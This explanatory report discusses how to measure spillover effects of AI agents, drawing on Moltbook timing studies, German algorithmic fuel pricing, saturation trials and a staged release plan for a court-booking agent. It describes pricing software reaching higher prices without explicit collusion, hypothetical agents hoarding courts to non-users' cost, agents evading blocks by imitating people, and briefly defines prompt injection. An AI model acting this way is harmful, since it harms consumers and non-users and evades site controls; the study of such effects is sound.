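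### Separating agents from their owners on Moltbook

Moltbook, an online forum where only agents are supposed to post, opened in January 2026. Within days, accounts on it had claimed to be conscious, announced a religion based on crustaceans and declared humanity obsolete. Meta bought the site that March, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026). Anyone using Moltbook to study how agents behave in a crowd first had to know which posts people had told their agents to write.

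Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from those prompted by people. Most agents on the site ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, to read and perhaps post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which makes the gaps between its posts uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an agent's gaps divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.2.

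Li treated agents below 0.5 as running by themselves and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% were in the first group, 55% in the second and the rest in between. Another 46,000 agents posted too rarely to classify.

Li then looked for the first account to post each of six themes that had made headlines. Three themes, including the claims of consciousness and the religion, began with irregular accounts, and none began with a clearly regular one. Agents' frequent references to "my human" followed suggestions in the site's instructions. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments collected in the first part of the study, nearly all on one day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, so one operator probably ran all four.

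The method is less reliable for individual agents. There is no set of posts of known origin to test it against, and the timing of an agent's posts had no relationship with signs of human influence in their content. Li's main check used a shutdown after a security breach, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Most of the first accounts to return were irregular, which Li takes as confirmation, but Li also writes that the regular agents resumed first. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, although the stated dates are about 68 hours apart. A gap that long can make a regular agent look irregular. An agent with 30 gaps of four hours and one of 68 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 1.9, so an analyst has to leave the shutdown out of the calculation.

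An owner may still have influenced an agent that posts on a steady schedule. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, studied this influence using 13.5 million posts and comments from 181,585 agents, as well as interviews and a survey of owners. They measured how much an agent's posts differed from one another in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. In a typical week, an agent's posts scored 0.49, compared with 0.79 for a human Reddit user's. An agent's posts also became more alike over its first weeks.

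Some agents stayed varied. Among the 53 owners who answered the survey, 69% of those with more varied agents judged their agents by originality, compared with 39% of the others. The two groups made changes about equally often, but the owners of varied agents were more likely to have changed the model's settings, tools or sources of information. Communities with more distinctive agents also had more varied posts from everyone else. The distinctive agents may have benefited the others in this way, or they may have joined communities that were livelier to begin with.

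Whether a crowd of agents acts for one person or many also matters outside Moltbook. A council that receives 10,000 objections to a new road from one person's agents can deal with that person. But if the objections come from 10,000 residents whose agents each read about the road and offered to write a letter, the council has to change how it handles objections.

### Pricing software at petrol stations

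German petrol stations provide a longer record of what happens as software spreads. Pricing software that learns from experience became widely available to them in 2017, and the stations had to report their prices to a public database. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

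The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes a day or faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test. Adopters might have been unusual in other ways, so the researchers relied on differences between brands, because a station's decision depended less on its own circumstances if its brand's headquarters encouraged adoption.

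Adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put that rise at almost 40% and the average effect of adoption at about 15% in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Hammond and colleagues' figure of 28% for markets with two stations comes from an earlier draft.

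Faster reactions may explain why every station had to adopt the software. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, so each makes €100 an hour. One cuts its price by 2 cents and takes 500 litres of the other's sales, which raises its profit to €120. If the other station takes half a day to respond, the cut is profitable. If software matches the cut within minutes, both stations sell 1,000 litres at a margin of 8 cents and make only €80, so neither has much reason to cut. When only one station has the software, it can still gain by undercutting its slower neighbour. Clark and Ershov report that stations in fully adopting markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately.

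A trial with one station in each town would therefore have found no increase in margins, and drivers would have had no warning. Prices could also rise without anyone arranging a cartel, which makes the case hard for competition authorities, who usually look for evidence that companies communicated.

Later research supports the concern but complicates the pattern:

- **Sweden.** Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, knew exactly which stations used which software. Only a handful used AI, and their margins were somewhat lower on average. This is compatible with the German result, which predicts no rise when few stations adopt.
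- **Online shops.** *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay in which faster pricing technology raised prices for all sellers even when only some had it. Universal adoption is therefore not always necessary.
- **Rented housing.** *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) cites a finding that landlords who shared a pricing algorithm set rents as if they took one another's profits into account. It argues that a shared supplier can have similar effects wherever competitors hand over rapid decisions to it, including in electricity markets.

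Researchers still disagree about how algorithms come to charge high prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes discrepancies between the experiments and the German evidence that may weaken both. The experiments also mostly involve two sellers with identical software, and theory predicts that high prices are harder to sustain with more sellers.

Germany has since tried to control petrol prices directly. From April 2026 stations could raise prices only once a day, at noon. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026), which compares about 15,000 stations in the weeks before and after the change, links it to higher margins. But the rule took effect at every German station on the same day, so there were no German stations without it to compare them with. If the government had started with half the regions, chosen at random, it could have learned much more about the rule's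 effects.

### Randomising the share of users

Developers often release a product in stages, to 1% of customers at first and then to more. Even if they choose the 1% at random, comparing users with non-users misses spillovers. A saturation design solves this. Researchers randomly set the share of people in each town or market who will be offered an agent, then randomly choose those people within each one.

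In the notation used earlier, f(1, a) is a user's average outcome when a share a of people have agents, and f(0, a) is a non-user's. The design can measure three effects:

- **Direct effect:** f(1, a) − f(0, a), the gap between users and non-users in the same town.
- **Spillover on non-users:** f(0, a) − f(0, 0), the change in a non-user's outcome because other people have agents.
- **Total effect:** a × f(1, a) + (1 − a) × f(0, a) − f(0, 0), the change in the average outcome for everyone in the town.

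The total effect equals the adoption rate times the direct effect, plus the spillover. For the driving test slots at 5% adoption, the direct effect is plus 79 percentage points and the spillover is minus 4 percentage points, so the total effect is zero.

Now suppose a company has an agent that books public tennis courts. Each town in its trial has 1,000 players who want a court each week and 400 bookings available. Without agents, 360 players get a court, and 40 courts stand empty because of late cancellations. The trial might produce results like these:

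| Share with agents | Users who get a court | Non-users who get a court | Direct effect | Spillover | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 36% | – | – | – |
| 25% | 66% | 30% | +36 | −6 | +3 |
| 50% | 56% | 24% | +32 | −12 | +4 |
| 75% | 44% | 8% | +36 | −28 | −1 |
| 100% | 34% | – | – | – | −2 |

In these invented results, agents at first fill cancelled courts, which helps the town as a whole. Once most players have an agent, the agents start booking courts that the players might not use, and more courts stand empty than before. The direct effect is the same when 75% of players have an agent as when 25% do, so a company that measured only that effect would not notice that the benefit to the town had become a loss.

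Such trials need many towns. If the share of players who get a court normally varies between towns with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a trial needs about 25 towns at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a total effect of 4 percentage points. A trial with five levels would need about 125 towns. Using earlier booking records to adjust for existing differences between towns could reduce that number.

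The towns also have to be separate markets. If players drive to the next town for a court, agents in one town affect players in another, and the comparison underestimates the spillover. Agents that buy clothes from national shops put every town in the same market. Companies such as DoorDash, which delivers food, partly solve this problem for their own software by switching a whole city between two versions at random times and comparing the periods. This works for measuring effects on delivery times, which respond within minutes, but not on the booking rules of a council that takes a year to change them.

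### The French job-placement trial

In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used a large-scale saturation design to study a French programme in which private agencies helped young, educated people who had been unemployed for months to find work. They randomly assigned 235 local areas to offer the programme to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible jobseekers, then randomly chose which jobseekers in each area would be offered it.

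Eight months later, people who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job than people who had not. But jobseekers in participating areas who were not offered help had done worse than similar people in areas with no programme. With only the first comparison, as in an ordinary trial, the programme would have looked like a success. The people offered help had apparently taken some jobs that the others would have got, especially where work was scarce. The gains also faded over time, and the programme seemed to have very little net benefit.

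The trial shows that researchers can measure a spillover among real people and employers, and that it can be large enough to reverse a policy conclusion. But the design is demanding. Only about a third of the people offered help took it up, which diluted every effect. Even with 235 areas, the researchers could not reliably trace how displacement changed as the share of people offered help rose from a quarter to three-quarters. An assessor would need to trace that kind of change to find a threshold in the use of agents.

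French officials had one advantage that AI developers lack. Jobseekers could not get the programme from anyone else.

### Whether a release can be an experiment

Philosophers have long described introducing a technology as an experiment on society, an idea that Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger set out in a textbook on engineering ethics. Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, sees the appeal of this idea because people who think they are running an experiment will monitor the results and expect to be able to stop. But he denies that introducing a technology is an experiment in the scientific sense.

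Kroes describes an experimenter as someone who stands outside the system under study, decides how to set it up and controls the conditions. An electricity network consists of laws, bills and operators as well as cables. The people in it have their own views of what it is for, and they can go on strike or redesign part of it, so nobody controls it from outside. Stopping the experiment may not restore the system, just as an engineer who has buckled a beam to test its strength can't get the original beam back. And if developers redesign the technology as they go, he thinks it becomes unclear what they have learned and which version it applies to.

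One reply uses Kroes's own distinction between an experiment's set-up and conditions, which experimenters control, and its outcome, which they never do. In the tennis trial, researchers need to control only the share of players who are offered an agent. If a council responds by charging a booking fee, the experiment is still valid, because that response is one of the things the researchers want to measure. Similarly, Crépon and colleagues learned what the programme had done even though French employers hired whomever they wanted.

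This reply doesn't cover an ordinary product launch, in which the company chooses the most promising markets first and changes the price and the product whenever sales fall short. It also fails if an institution above the towns responds, because every town then changes at once, as would happen if the national government banned court-booking agents halfway through.

Another reply is to accept a looser kind of experiment. Kroes mentions "design experiments", in which practitioners repeatedly improve an intervention and nobody is fully in control, though he doubts that they count as experiments. Ibo van de Poel (2016), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, is more concerned with introducing a technology responsibly than with isolating causes. He wants its promoters to monitor it, expand its use gradually, keep it flexible and remain able to stop.

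A staged release can combine the two approaches if the developer changes the agent only between stages. This would address the worry that the agent changes while people are still learning from it. The drawback is that a developer that normally updates its model every few months might have to keep an old version running for a year.

### Consent, slow effects and competitors

A trial of the tennis agent would also affect players who hadn't agreed to take part, and they couldn't opt out of living in a town where courts had become harder to get. Kroes warns against simply transferring the medical rule of informed consent to new technologies. Individual consent can't work here, because one objector could stop the trial for the whole town. An elected council could agree on residents' behalf if it announced the trial, let people complain and had the power to end it. Van de Poel's conditions include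 approval by democratically legitimate bodies and special protection for vulnerable people.

Whether a trial is acceptable depends largely on what people without agents could lose. Researchers can justify a trial in which some people miss a game of tennis, but not one in which they miss a place in emergency housing. For housing, researchers should stay with simulations or keep enough places outside the trial for people without agents. Ordinary releases raise the same problem, because companies don't ask non-users for permission to sell agents to their neighbours. A trial at least measures what non-users lose, but researchers who deliberately set a town's share of agent users at 75% are responsible for the result in a way that no single seller in an open market is.

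Some effects take longer to develop than a trial lasts. Margins at German petrol stations rose gradually after adoption, so a three-month study could have missed most of the increase. The French gains faded, so an early measurement would have made the programme look better than it was. People may also behave differently if they know a trial will end. A council is unlikely to build a new booking system for agents that will be gone by the autumn, so a short trial would miss the response that matters most.

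Keeping some towns without agents for several years would help, although the agents in the other towns would probably be much more capable by then. The researchers would still learn about the combined effect of several generations of agents, but they could not tell which generation had caused it.

Competitors are the hardest problem for a single developer. If rivals' agents are already available, the towns assigned to 0% won't stay at 0%. Suppose 20% of players everywhere use a rival's agent. A developer that offers its own agent to half of the remaining players in some towns raises the share there to 60%. Researchers can still compare 60% with 20% if they count every developer's agents, but they can't learn the effect of going from 0% to 20%. Customers in the towns without the developer's agent may also sign up with the rival.

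The tennis courts' booking site is in a better position to run a trial because it could limit agents from all developers. It could require every agent to use a pass, issue passes to a different share of players in each town and block agents without one. Some agents would get past the block by imitating a person, as ticket bots do, so the site would have to estimate how many. A hospital group, a court service or a flat-listing website could run the same kind of trial.

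### A release plan for the tennis agent

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, recommend that a person who delegates work to an agent should set its limits in advance, including the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. Checking every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and checking only the overall pattern may reveal harm too late. Their proposal concerns one person and one agent. The same idea could apply to a whole population of users, with the booking site and the developer agreeing beforehand on what would make them slow down:

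1. **Baseline.** For three months before release, they record how many players get a court, how many courts stand empty and how people book. They publish the plan and its thresholds.
2. **Small pilot.** About 1% of players in a few towns get the agent. The developer looks for first-order problems, such as wrong bookings and stolen payment details.
3. **Saturation trial.** Other towns draw lots for their share of users. The agent stays the same for a year, apart from urgent security fixes.
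4. **Wider release.** The share rises in steps elsewhere, while a few towns stay without agents for longer.

| Measure | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unauthorised bookings | More than 1 in 1,000 | Stop all agents' bookings until the developer has fixed the fault |
| Non-users' chance of getting a court | More than 10 points below the baseline | Stop raising the share and reserve courts for people who book themselves |
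| Courts standing empty | More than 12% | Limit the number of bookings an agent can hold |
| New fees or restrictions | In more than a fifth of towns | Stop raising the share and find out who is paying |

The reserved courts and the limit on bookings resemble the allocation caps and priority queues that Lee and colleagues suggest for platforms where some users' agents monopolise appointments.

With the invented results, the second threshold would halt the release at 50%, which is also where the average player is best off. At that level, non-users have lost 12 points so that users could gain 20. Whether that is acceptable is a political question that more precise measurement can't answer. The towns should settle it before anyone knows the results, perhaps with a panel that includes players without agents.

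The plan should also allow the site to withdraw agents' passes in one town without affecting the others, and players should keep the bookings they already have. Switching the agents off will not bring back a receptionist who has left or players who have given up tennis. So each town should keep its phone line and its staff until the trial is over, even if hardly anyone calls, and the trial's budget should cover the cost of keeping the line open.

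### What developers do now

Developers often run small pilots. In August 2025 Anthropic offered an agent that works in the Chrome browser to 1,000 subscribers before opening it to more people. Its main concern was prompt injection, an attack in which hidden text on a web page gives an agent new instructions. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, pausing between releases to look for misuse. Both developers were looking mostly for harm that a single copy of the system could do or help someone do.

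Developers can also partly reverse a release. They can change or withdraw an agent that runs on their own computers, but not a model that people have already downloaded. They can't reopen a phone line that somebody else has closed, and current laws hardly require them to consider such closures.

No large AI developer has published a trial that randomly varies the share of people with agents across towns or markets, and none has committed to stop expanding a release if people without agents lose too much. Anthropic's Project Deal came closest to such a trial. It compared markets where everyone had the stronger model with markets where about half did, but there were only two markets of each kind, everyone in them had an agent, and most of the deals were imaginary.

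The baseline is the easiest missing part to supply. Without a developer's co-operation, a booking site can record how many people get an appointment, how long they wait and how they book. It has to start before agents become common, because nobody can collect those figures afterwards.
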